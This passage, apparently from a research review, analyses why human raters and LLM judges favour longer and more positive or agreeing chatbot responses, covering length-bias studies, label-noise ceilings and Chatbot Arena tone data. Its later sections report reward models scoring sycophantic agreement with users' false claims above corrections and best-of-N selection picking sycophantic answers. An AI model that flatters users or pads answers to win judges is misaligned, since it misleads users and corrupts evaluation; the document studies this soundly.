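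A second test removes that advantage by using pairs of responses from the same chatbot, which participants rated in the later turns of a conversation. Chen and colleagues used the weights from the first turns to predict which response a participant would prefer. The prediction was right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Length still counted in favour of a response, at 1.84 points per standard deviation. The text features therefore predict preferences between responses from the same chatbot only slightly better than chance.

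A selector for PRISM that is given the chatbots' names should therefore beat 65.8%, but one given only the text should be compared with a baseline that doesn't use the names.

Information about individuals improved the pooled model very little. The largest gain was 0.13 percentage points, from participants' comments on length and formatting in their other conversations. People differ in how much they like long responses, but a median of six conversations each was too few to measure the differences. The weights on length estimated from two random halves of each participant's conversations were almost uncorrelated.

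### Weak, null and reversed results

A large dataset can show a real but small preference for length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* examines HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. Chosen responses were an average of 2.87 words, or 16 characters, longer than rejected ones. That is less than 2% of the chosen texts' average length of about 956 characters, but the averages appear to include the conversation before the final reply, which is the same in both texts of a pair. If so, the final replies alone differ by a larger percentage.

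A small average difference in length is compatible with the 58% that Zhao and colleagues report, because the length rule's score depends on how often the chosen response is longer, not on how much longer it is. The score may also depend on which pairs are tested. Zhao and colleagues used a smaller split of the dataset, and Kirin found that people chose the longer reply only slightly more than half the time in the full test set. A single figure for all of HH-RLHF would also hide any difference between its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the harmlessness comparisons, a brief refusal may often beat a long answer to a dangerous request.

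Tone had even less effect. The correlation between a response's sentiment score and whether it was chosen was about 0.017. In a dataset with equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, this means their average scores differ by about 0.03 standard deviations. The correlation for politeness markers was about −0.007. In a separate classification of emotions, the chosen responses showed slightly more joy and love, and the rejected ones slightly more anger.

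These correlations may understate how well the positive-tone rule could match recorded preferences, because they pool all responses instead of comparing the two in each pair. Many of the sentiment scores were also close to −1 or +1, as word-list scores for long texts tend to be. If both texts in a pair begin with the same long conversation, it can push both scores to the same extreme and hide a difference in tone between the final replies.

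Features that barely separate chosen from rejected responses can still improve a learned model. When the researchers gave their best reward model the length of each response as a separate input, its pairwise accuracy rose from 72% to 75%. Adding toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt raised it to 83%. They attribute the gain to interactions between the features, which neither simple rule can use. However, an 11-point improvement from such weak features is surprising and needs replication.

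In at least one dataset, length made no visible difference to which responses people preferred. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had Alpaca-7B write several responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. Human annotators compared 500 pairs of these responses, with four people judging each pair. The preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words.

The length rule can score above or below 50% even when preferred and rejected responses have the same average length. Suppose the preferred response is five words longer in two pairs and ten words shorter in a third. The average difference is zero, but the length rule is right on two of the three pairs. With only 500 pairs, the standard error of the rule's accuracy would be about 2.2 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

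The design left little room for length to affect preferences, because one model wrote all the responses and none could exceed 128 tokens. Bansal and colleagues warn that their result does not mean people are indifferent to length in general. They contrast it with experiments that pad a response with repeated points, and with research on creative writing that found a preference for verbose text. Their result suggests that the length rule can fail when the candidates come from one model and have similar lengths.

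LLM judges sometimes reverse the usual preference for longer responses. Bansal and colleagues also collected choices from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and its preferred responses averaged 49.0 words against 50.2 for the others, a tiny difference. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rated responses one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7, those rated 2 averaged 32.4 words, while the averages for higher ratings were between 41.5 and 48.7. It may have penalized very short responses without preferring the longer of two adequate ones. Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for brevity in Soumik's experiment is clearer evidence of a reversal, because the longer version of each response there added no content.

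The length rule scores below 50% on labels from a judge that prefers shorter responses. If it is right on 45% of decided pairs in a large dataset, always picking the shorter response is right on 55%, and a learned selector should have to beat 55%.

Some datasets have more than two responses per prompt, so a random pick matches the recorded preference less than half the time. In PiKa, a synthetic dataset for training chatbots, the longest of five responses was the chosen one for 30.8% of prompts, against 20% for a random pick. Dividing the margin over chance by the gap between chance and a perfect score makes this result comparable with pairwise accuracy. For PiKa, this gives 10.8 / 80, or 13.5%, which is equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of 56.8%. By this measure, length is about as informative in PiKa as in WebGPT, where its pairwise accuracy is 55.7%.

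### The ceiling set by inconsistent labels

A person who judges the same pair of responses twice sometimes picks a different one the second time, and a selector that always gives the same answer for that pair can't match both choices. The highest possible accuracy on a dataset is therefore usually below 100%, and repeated judgements can be used to estimate how far below.

If a person has a settled preference in every pair and each recorded choice matches it with probability p, a selector that always picked the preferred response would match a share p of the recorded choices. No selector could do better without predicting which recorded choices differ from the person's preference.

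Researchers can't observe p directly, but they can ask the same person twice and count how often the two choices agree. The choices agree if both match the settled preference, which has probability p², or if both are slips, which has probability (1 − p)². Two slips agree because a pair offers only one wrong answer. If c is the share of repeated pairs with the same choice both times, then

p² + (1 − p)² = c, which gives p = ½ [1 + √(2c − 1)].

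In an October 2026 study of memory use in chatbots, people who judged a pair twice made the same choice 73.9% of the time, so c is 0.739. Then 2c − 1 is 0.478, its square root is 0.691, and p is 0.846. The best possible accuracy on data like these would be about 85%.

One of the calculation's two assumptions is that the errors are independent. If people remember their first choice and repeat it to be consistent, c will be too high, and so will the ceiling. A longer gap between the two sessions reduces this problem, though some people's tastes may change in the meantime.

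The second assumption, that a slip is equally likely on every pair, is less realistic because some pairs contrast a good answer with nonsense and others are nearly tied. Bansal and colleagues found some evidence of this when they collected both direct comparisons and separate ratings for the same responses. The two sets of results conflicted mainly on pairs with similar ratings.

For a given consistency, the highest accuracy a selector can reach is lower when some pairs are harder to judge than others. If people were perfectly consistent on 47.8% of pairs and chose at random on the remaining 52.2%, they would repeat their choice on all the clear pairs and half of the others, which gives the same consistency of 73.9%. The best selector would also be right on all the clear pairs and half of the others, so its accuracy would be 73.9% rather than 85%.

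These two cases give the highest and lowest possible ceilings. For a pair on which choices match the settled preference with probability pᵢ, two choices agree with probability ½ + ½(2pᵢ − 1)². The average of the squares of a set of numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average, so the formula with equal errors gives the highest ceiling for a given c. Because 2pᵢ − 1 lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than the number itself, so the ceiling can't be lower than c. A test–retest consistency of 73.9% therefore means the ceiling is between 74% and 85%.

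### When the labels come from different people

Test–retest consistency measures how often a person makes the same choice when shown the same responses again. Most preference datasets combine choices from many people, and a selector usually has no information about who made each choice. Differences in taste therefore limit its accuracy, as does each person's inconsistency, so a ceiling based on test–retest data is too high.

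The comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected show how low agreement between people can be. They took the majority choice of three annotators for each of the 500 pairs and checked how often a fourth annotator agreed with it. If only the majority or only the fourth annotator called a pair equal, that counted as half an agreement. The fourth annotator scored 62.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 60.5%, while random picks between the two responses would score 50%. An LLM judge with an accuracy in the low sixties therefore does about as well as a person on these pairs.

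A selector could score above the human figure of 62.7%, since it could predict the majority better than one annotator does. To estimate a rough ceiling, suppose as before that each annotator independently matches a shared preference with probability p. Then a majority of three matches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), and a fourth annotator agrees with that majority 62.7% of the time if p is about 0.71. The best selector would reach about 71% when the labels come from single annotators and about 80% when they come from majorities of three. This estimate ignores the special treatment of ties and again assumes that all pairs are equally hard.

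Collecting several labels per pair raises the best possible score, because taking the majority cancels some of the annotators' mistakes. It can also raise the length rule's score if annotators share a preference for longer responses, since majority labels reflect that preference more reliably than single labels do. The rule's accuracy may therefore differ between two datasets because one has more labels per pair, even if annotators liked long responses equally in both.

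Recorded preferences also depend on how people are asked for them. Bansal and colleagues converted people's ratings into choices and compared these with direct choices between the same responses. The two disagreed on 58% of human comparisons, counting cases where only one method gave a tie. So a length-rule score from PRISM, where people rated each response, is not directly comparable with one from a site where people vote between two responses.

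### Reading a score between chance and the ceiling

A score is easier to interpret as a share of the distance between chance and the ceiling:

share of the range = (accuracy − 0.5) / (ceiling − 0.5)

Suppose the length rule scores 60% on a dataset, a reward model scores 70%, and people who judge the dataset's pairs twice make the same choice 73.9% of the time. The table shows both scores under the two extreme ceilings.

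| Selector | Accuracy | Share of the range, ceiling 84.6% | Share of the range, ceiling 73.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length rule | 60% | 29% | 42% |
| Reward model | 70% | 58% | 84% |

With the higher ceiling, the reward model could still gain 14.6 points, and a better model may be worth developing. With the lower ceiling, it could gain less than 4 points, and better labels would probably help more than a better model. The length rule's accuracy is the same in both cases, but it looks weak against the higher ceiling and fairly strong against the lower one.

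The ceiling does not affect how the two selectors compare. The length rule has half the reward model's margin over chance in both columns, because both selectors' margins are divided by the same number. Anyone without repeated labels can still report this ratio, but not how much room for improvement remains.

Inconsistent labels also make every selector look less accurate than it is at predicting what people really prefer. Let q be the share of pairs in which a selector picks the response that matches the settled preference. If slips have nothing to do with the selector's choices, it agrees with the recorded choice when both are right or both are wrong:

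accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When p is 0.846, a recorded accuracy of 60% corresponds to a q of about 64%, and 70% corresponds to about 79%. The length rule may therefore match settled preferences more often than its recorded accuracy suggests.

This correction fails if slips depend on length. A rater in a hurry may pick the longer response because it looks more thorough, then choose the shorter one after reading both carefully. The length rule would match the hurried choice but not the careful one, so part of its accuracy would come from predicting mistakes. Repeated judgements of the same pairs can be used to check for this. If slips are independent of length, then among the pairs where a person changed their mind, the first and second choices should favour the longer response about equally often. If the quicker choices favour it more, slips depend on length.

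A ceiling should come from the same dataset as the scores, because consistency depends on the prompts, the raters and how similar the responses are. A few hundred repeated judgements are enough for a usable estimate. If the same people judge 400 pairs twice and the consistency is again 73.9%, its standard error is about 2.2 points. The upper ceiling of 84.6% then has a margin of error of about 3 points, much smaller than the gap between the upper and lower ceilings.

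## Why longer responses win

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for why longer responses win, and several may be true at once. The length rule's accuracy isn't enough to determine which explanations are true, but the answer affects how much a selector should rely on length.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Content: longer responses contain more that is useful | Extra detail wins, but repetition and padding don't |
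| Cue: raters who can't check the content take length as a sign of effort or knowledge | Extra text raises confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, most of all among people who know little about the subject |
| Model strength: better chatbots write more | Length makes no difference among responses from the same chatbot |
| Refusals: brief refusals and failed answers lose | Length makes no difference between two complete answers |
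| Imitation: LLM judges learned the habit from human choices | Judges favour length where their training data did |

Imitation applies only to judges and reward models, so it can't account for the preferences of people.

### Stronger chatbots and brief refusals

Length still matters when one chatbot writes all the responses. In 2023, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* tested this with GPT-4 as the judge. Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot, wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, including one for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a draw. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer on all three prompts, and almost always did when the gap in word count was large.

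Newer judges also favour longer answers, even after adjusting for which chatbot wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question. Among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, a doubling of length went with a gain of 1.31 places, after adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. In the study's other task, which used simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the gain per doubling was 1.66 places when judges saw two turns of the conversation and 3.00 places when they saw six.

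In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that people also tended to prefer longer responses, even among responses from the same chatbot. Model strength may still add to the length rule's accuracy when a dataset mixes strong and weak chatbots, but it can't fully explain why longer responses win.

Refusals are short and often unpopular, so they could give the length rule some easy wins. Figures from *Preferred, Not Safer*, which analyses clinicians' comparisons of responses from 13 models, allow a rough estimate of how many. Simple text rules classed 5.11% of the shorter responses as refusals, against 1.59% of the longer ones. Suppose that every pair contains one response from each group, that a refusal always loses to an answer, and that all other pairs are coin flips. Only the shorter response is a refusal in 0.0511 × (1 − 0.0159), or 5.0%, of pairs, and only the longer one is in 1.5%. The length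 rule is then right on

5.0% + ½ × (100% − 5.0% − 1.5%) = 51.8% of pairs.

Refusals at these rates would therefore add less than two points to the length rule's accuracy, too little to explain scores of 55% to 63%. Refusals could matter more in datasets where chatbots refuse many requests, although raters sometimes prefer the refusal there.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the effect of length from the rest of a response's quality. They assume that quality, as a judge sees it, has two parts:

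quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the response. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the response a reader could not have predicted from the prompt. It usually rises with length, but repeating a text adds no information.

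They tested each part on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. GPT-4 answered each one normally, then wrote other answers under special instructions. GPT-4 also judged each special answer against the normal one. Special answers that were neither better nor worse would win 50% of the time.

To test desirability, the researchers kept information mass as constant as they could. Answers that GPT-4 deliberately made biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of trivial asides won far fewer than half of their comparisons, while answers written to be logical won more than half. The researchers also joined three copies of the normal answer, which tripled the length without adding information, and this version won less than half the time.

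To test information mass, GPT-4 was asked for either a concise answer or a detailed one. Twenty-five researchers and technology professionals, all familiar with language models, also compared the answers.

| Answer | Opponent | Wins, GPT-4 as judge | Wins, people as judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | Normal answer | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| Detailed | Normal answer | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Concise | Answer of similar length | 28.4% | 29.6% |
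| Detailed | Answer of similar length | 55.4% | 56.0% |

When the opposing answer was of similar length, people's preferences were about half as strong. The win rate of concise answers went from 39.2 points below 50% to 20.4 points below, and that of detailed answers went from 11.6 points above to 6.0 above. This suggests that length, or the information that comes with it, accounts for roughly half the difference. The estimate is crude because "similar length" meant the same 200-word range, so a 50-word answer could be compared with one of 190 words. GPT-4 also wrote the opposing answers to a word target, which may have changed their quality.

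For GPT-4, these results favour the content explanation over a preference for more words, since detailed answers won while repetitive and trivia-filled ones lost. They don't establish the formula, because Hu and colleagues assume, without testing, that its two parts add together. Entropy also can't distinguish useful information from useless. The answers full of trivial asides had about as much information mass as the normal ones and still lost, so desirability has to cover everything that entropy misses. Asking for detail may also change an answer's accuracy or relevance, in which case the second test varied both parts at once.

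### Length as a sign of knowledge

The best evidence that people use length as a cue comes from an experiment on trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people a language model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

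People were more confident with short explanations than with the nine-word version, and long explanations raised their confidence further. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, so the data were 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it didn't.

The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

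Most participants probably couldn't check the answers to the multiple-choice questions, which covered school and professional subjects. After giving their estimates, they answered the questions themselves and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time.

Each participant saw a question only once, with one explanation, so the study did not test which explanation people prefer. The longer explanations also contained more reasoning, so people may have responded to the reasoning rather than the length. But if people tend to choose the response they find more believable, the same effect would favor longer responses whether or not they are correct.

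Raters may also judge a response without reading all of it. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had 300 people compare pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The screen blurred the text until a participant moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers record what each person read. Participants skipped the later parts of responses disproportionately often. A rater who skips the end of a response can't be persuaded by what it says, but can still see how long the response is. The skipping therefore fits the cue explanation, though it doesn't show that length influenced the choices. Having to uncover the text may also have made people skip more than usual.

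Some LLM judges favor longer responses even when the extra text is worthless. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller judge, answers containing the same text three times won considerably more often. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* describes an experiment in which Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) paired long clinical responses with unrelated questions, and some judges still gave the responses high scores. The idea that longer responses win because they contain more useful content can't explain either result.

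### When experts compare medical answers

If people use length as a cue only when they can't check the content, experts should rely on it less. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, more than 700 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons, and the responses they chose were still longer than those they rejected. Experts may also use length as a cue, or the longer responses may have been more useful to them.

In about 5,170 of these comparisons, the clinician also scored both responses on safety-related criteria, from −2 to +2. Comparing these scores with the clinicians' choices shows whether they chose the response they had scored lower.

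| Criterion | Chosen response scored higher | Same score | Chosen response scored lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

Clinicians rarely chose a response they considered less accurate or more harmful. When safety scores don't explain a choice, it is usually because the two responses scored the same and the clinician chose on some other basis. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen response had no advantage on any safety criterion.

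To find out what else matters, the researchers predicted the choices from different groups of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than chance and rises as the predictions improve. It was 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness scores, 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness, and 0.731 for all the features. The first two groups therefore overlap heavily, and adding length, clarity and completeness to the accuracy and harmlessness scores improves the fit by at most 0.180.

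The researchers call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but a complete answer has more content as well as more words. Clinicians also rated clarity and completeness as well as safety, so a good overall impression could have raised all of these ratings. The figures don't show how much length contributes by itself.

Clinicians also gave a negative accuracy score to more of the longer responses (49.6%) than the shorter ones (24.1%). This doesn't show that the longer of two responses to the same case was less accurate, because the models answered different cases and harder cases may call for longer responses. Accuracy failures also rose with the length of the case description, from 23.7% to 38.7%.

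Long responses may also be harder to judge. Among shorter responses, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to have higher accuracy scores, with a correlation of 0.62 across models. Among longer responses, the correlation was 0.01. The cue explanation predicts a drop like this if clinicians check long responses less thoroughly, but correlations across about a dozen models are imprecise.

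*The Judge Is Not Impartial* can't yet show whether its LLM judges overvalue length, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. The judges' written scoring criteria are unlikely to account for much of the length effect, although one of the five was completeness, which could favour longer answers. When the researchers repeated the ranking for 100 questions without any criteria, 91.5% of pairs of answers kept the same order.

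### Habits learned from human data

Human raters often choose the longer response, and *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* suggests that models trained on their choices could learn to do the same. The paper compared GPT-4's choices with people's on HH-RLHF. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 agreed with people more often when people had chosen the longer response, scoring 0.33 and 0.43 respectively on the paper's measure of length bias.

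Hu and colleagues found the same tendency in training data and in reward models. In 14 widely used preference datasets, the chosen responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. When ten reward models scored GPT-4's concise, normal and detailed answers, all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest.

Training can turn a slight preference for longer responses into a consistent one. Suppose people choose the longer response 58% of the time and a judge has learned nothing else about their preferences. It estimates a 58% chance for the longer response in every pair, so if it has to pick a winner, it always picks the longer one. Real judges have learned much more than this, but a slight preference for length can still decide every pair in which the other differences balance out.

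Not all judges exaggerate people's preference for length. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured the detailed answers slightly more than people did, but it also penalized the concise ones less. In Soumik's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred brevity. Imitation is also hard to tell from good judgement, because a judge that recognizes useful detail will agree with people who value it. Changing the training data is a better test. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in a reward model's training data, the model's accuracy fell almost to chance, which suggests that it had learned to rely on length.

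### When length stops helping

Among very long answers, extra length adds little and may hurt. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions within five word-count ranges, then judge those answers against its normal ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Word range | Average words | Information mass | Wins against the normal answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
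| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Each step adds roughly 170 to 210 words. The first three raise the win rate by 26.6, 15.2 and 8.6 points, and the last lowers it by 4.2. Information mass continues to rise, so it can't explain the fall. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers are less desirable, for example because they are less consistent, but they didn't measure this. The fall is only about 1.8 times its standard error if the two win rates are independent, so the exact peak is uncertain. The flattening before it is much clearer. Zilinskas and colleagues found a similar pattern in French votes, where extra tokens helped short answers much more than long ones.

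Extra length can also make a response worse when the question needs only a short answer. One AlpacaEval instruction asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer with well over 500 words of reasoning, while people preferred a much shorter one. The researchers chose this one example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often judges make this mistake.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the value of length depends on the question. Someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" wants a detailed response, they say, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct one. In Reddit answers from four categories, including baking and legal advice, they found that the correlation between length and people's ratings varied by category. The weight of length also varied in PRISM, where it was greater when the prompt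 was longer or the topic was controversial.

If Bu and colleagues are right, a selector that always ignores length will make avoidable mistakes. As evidence, they cite two existing methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. One lowered accuracy on WebGPT from 62.2% to 59.1%, and the other lowered it to 57.9%. The methods may have removed a reasonable preference for detail. But accuracy here means agreement with people's choices, so removing a bias that people share would also lower it.

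Their main test splits the pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups by the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, not by how much detail the questions need. An ordinary reward model was wrong on 19.5% of the length-sensitive pairs and 64.2% of the length-neutral ones. The gap shows that the model relied on length, but not that some questions call for longer answers than others.

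A user who asks for one sentence presumably wants a short response, but the length rule would still choose the longer one. Hu and colleagues didn't test this case. They told the model writing the answer to be concise, but didn't include that instruction in the user's question. The closest evidence comes from PRISM, where participants who had asked for shorter responses in other conversations gave length less weight. A direct test would add "answer in one sentence" to half of a set of prompts and compare how often the longer response wins with and without the request.

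### Separating useful content from a cue

The results from single chatbots and the low refusal rates rule out model strength and refusals as complete explanations. Useful content is much harder to separate from the use of length as a cue, because longer responses usually contain more information. The recorded choice is the same whether a person read the response and valued its extra detail or merely noticed that it was longer.

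One way to test whether raters use length as a cue or want the extra content is to add words without adding content, as in the padding tests described in "Testing a selector with edited responses and larger pools". Another is to keep the responses the same and change how well raters can check them. Two groups could compare the same pairs of answers to factual questions, with only one group given verified reference answers. That group should choose the longer answer less often than the other if raters use length as a cue, and about as often if they want the extra content. The pairs should include many in which the shorter answer is correct and the longer one is wrong, because those are the pairs where relying on length would most mislead raters.

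## Why positive and flattering responses win

Chatbot Arena's voters chose very positive responses over neutral ones in almost two out of three votes, but sentiment was almost unrelated to preference in PRISM and HH-RLHF. Experiments suggest that people mainly reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, or at least for not telling them they are wrong, both of which a tone score measures poorly.

### Tone in Chatbot Arena votes

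In April 2025, LMArena used its five tone labels to test whether voters reward tone as well as length and formatting. The table shows how often a response with the row's tone beat one with the column's tone.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very negative | – | 64.8% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| Negative | 35.2% | – | 36.1% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
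| Neutral | 46.0% | 63.9% | – | 41.4% | 36.3% |
| Positive | 59.7% | 70.7% | 58.6% | – | 45.0% |
| Very positive | 57.0% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | – |

The more positive tone won in eight of the ten pairings. The exceptions were very negative responses, which beat negative ones 64.8% of the time and neutral ones 54.0%. LMArena suggests that these wins come from prompts such as "Roast me", where a chatbot that plays along does better than one that avoids the request. Some voters may also have asked trick questions and rewarded blunt corrections. The 54.0% result could also be chance. It would take at least 625 votes for that result to be two standard errors above 50%, and LMArena doesn't give vote counts.

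These win rates allow a rough estimate of the positive-tone rule's accuracy. In the invented mix from "Building the length rule and the positive-tone rule", 60% of responses are neutral, 30% positive, 5% very positive and 5% negative. If the two labels in a pair are independent, the rule decides 54.5% of pairs and is right on 60% of those. With half credit for ties, it scores 55.7%. It would be about as accurate as the length rule on the pairs it decides, but it would decide far fewer pairs.

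The win rates don't show that tone caused the wins. LMArena started the study because newer chatbots seemed more expressive than older ones, and the newer ones are probably better in other ways too. Cheerful responses may also be longer. LMArena's sample of a very positive response is about five times as long as its neutral sample.

A regression can control for some of these differences. LMArena's ranking model already gives each chatbot a strength score and adjusts for length and formatting. LMArena added the tone labels and an emoji count to this model, and also fitted a version with tone and emoji as its only style features.

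| Feature | All style features | Tone and emoji only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headings | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Part of the apparent effect of tone comes from length and formatting. The gap between the coefficients for very positive and neutral tone falls by 38%, from 0.088 to 0.054, when the regression includes length and formatting. The emoji coefficient is slightly negative in both versions. LMArena gives no standard errors, so the true value may well be zero, but there is no evidence here that adding emoji wins votes after controlling for the tone label.

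The coefficient for length is more than eight times the one for very positive tone, but the two can't be compared directly because each measures the effect of one unit of its feature, and LMArena doesn't say what the units are. If length entered the regression as the relative length difference and each tone label as 0 or 1, doubling a response's length would add 0.33 × 0.2381, or 0.079, to the log-odds of winning. Changing its tone from neutral to very positive would add 0.054, so doubling the length would have only about one and a half times the effect.

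In those units, the change of tone would raise a 50% chance of winning to 51.4%, far below the 63.7% in the table of win rates. Either the units are different, or most of the raw advantage came from which chatbots wrote the cheerful responses. LMArena warns that positive tone may go along with better answers. Rewriting the same answer in several tones would separate the effect of tone from that of quality, as described in "Testing a selector with edited responses and larger pools".

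### Agreement with the user's beliefs

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked directly at whether responses agree with the user, which tone labels don't record. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict people's choices with a logistic regression of the same form as the fitted length-and-tone baseline, which has only two features.

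Each feature counted as −1, 0 or +1, depending on which response had more of it. The researchers used a Bayesian version and assumed at the start that the weights were close to zero, so a feature got a large weight only if the data clearly supported it.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response was chosen, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

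Users are often right, so a response that matches their beliefs may simply be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. It used conversations from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. When the user made a claim, an LLM judge labelled the claim's validity and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

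Their counts show how well a rule that always picks the more agreeable response would do.

| Dataset | Pairs | Coverage | Accuracy on decided pairs | Ties count as half right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 60.4% | 58.8% | 55.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 48.2% | 58.9% | 54.3% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 30.1% | 52.5% | 50.7% |

On HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, this rule is about as accurate as the length rule on the pairs it decides, but it leaves many more ties. On Community Alignment, it is barely better than chance.

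The next table groups some of the pairs by kind of claim. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
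| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The HH-RLHF results fit this conclusion better than the Chatbot Arena results do. The largest Chatbot Arena figure they list is for invalid claims about morals or relationships, where agreement is least appropriate. That figure may be imprecise, because their groups can contain little more than 100 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 7 points, but it would still be well above zero. Across all kinds of claim, preferred responses in both datasets were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately.

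Sharma and colleagues tested agreement with false claims more directly. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a response that convincingly agreed with the user against a plain correction and against a correction that also explained why the user was wrong. The reward model used in training Claude 2 scored agreement above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

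The 95% figure probably overstates the appeal of agreement. The plain corrections gave no details, so the reward model may have been responding to explanation or length rather than agreement. The agreeing responses were also unusually persuasive, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model.

For each pair, five crowdworkers without internet access compared the agreeing response with the explained correction. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's conversation, so the agreement didn't flatter them. When they chose the agreeing response, it was probably because they found its false argument convincing and couldn't check it.

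A reward model's bias toward agreement can have large effects in best-of-N selection. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect selector, which always preferred a truthful response, still chose a sycophantic one for about 25% of the misconceptions, while the Claude 2 reward model did so for about 75%. When a model without those instructions wrote the candidates, however, choosing with the same reward model made the responses less likely to repeat users' mistakes.

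### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought it came from an AI or a person. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

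The table gives the difference that sycophancy made, on seven-point scales for most outcomes and a scale from 0 to 7 for trust.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
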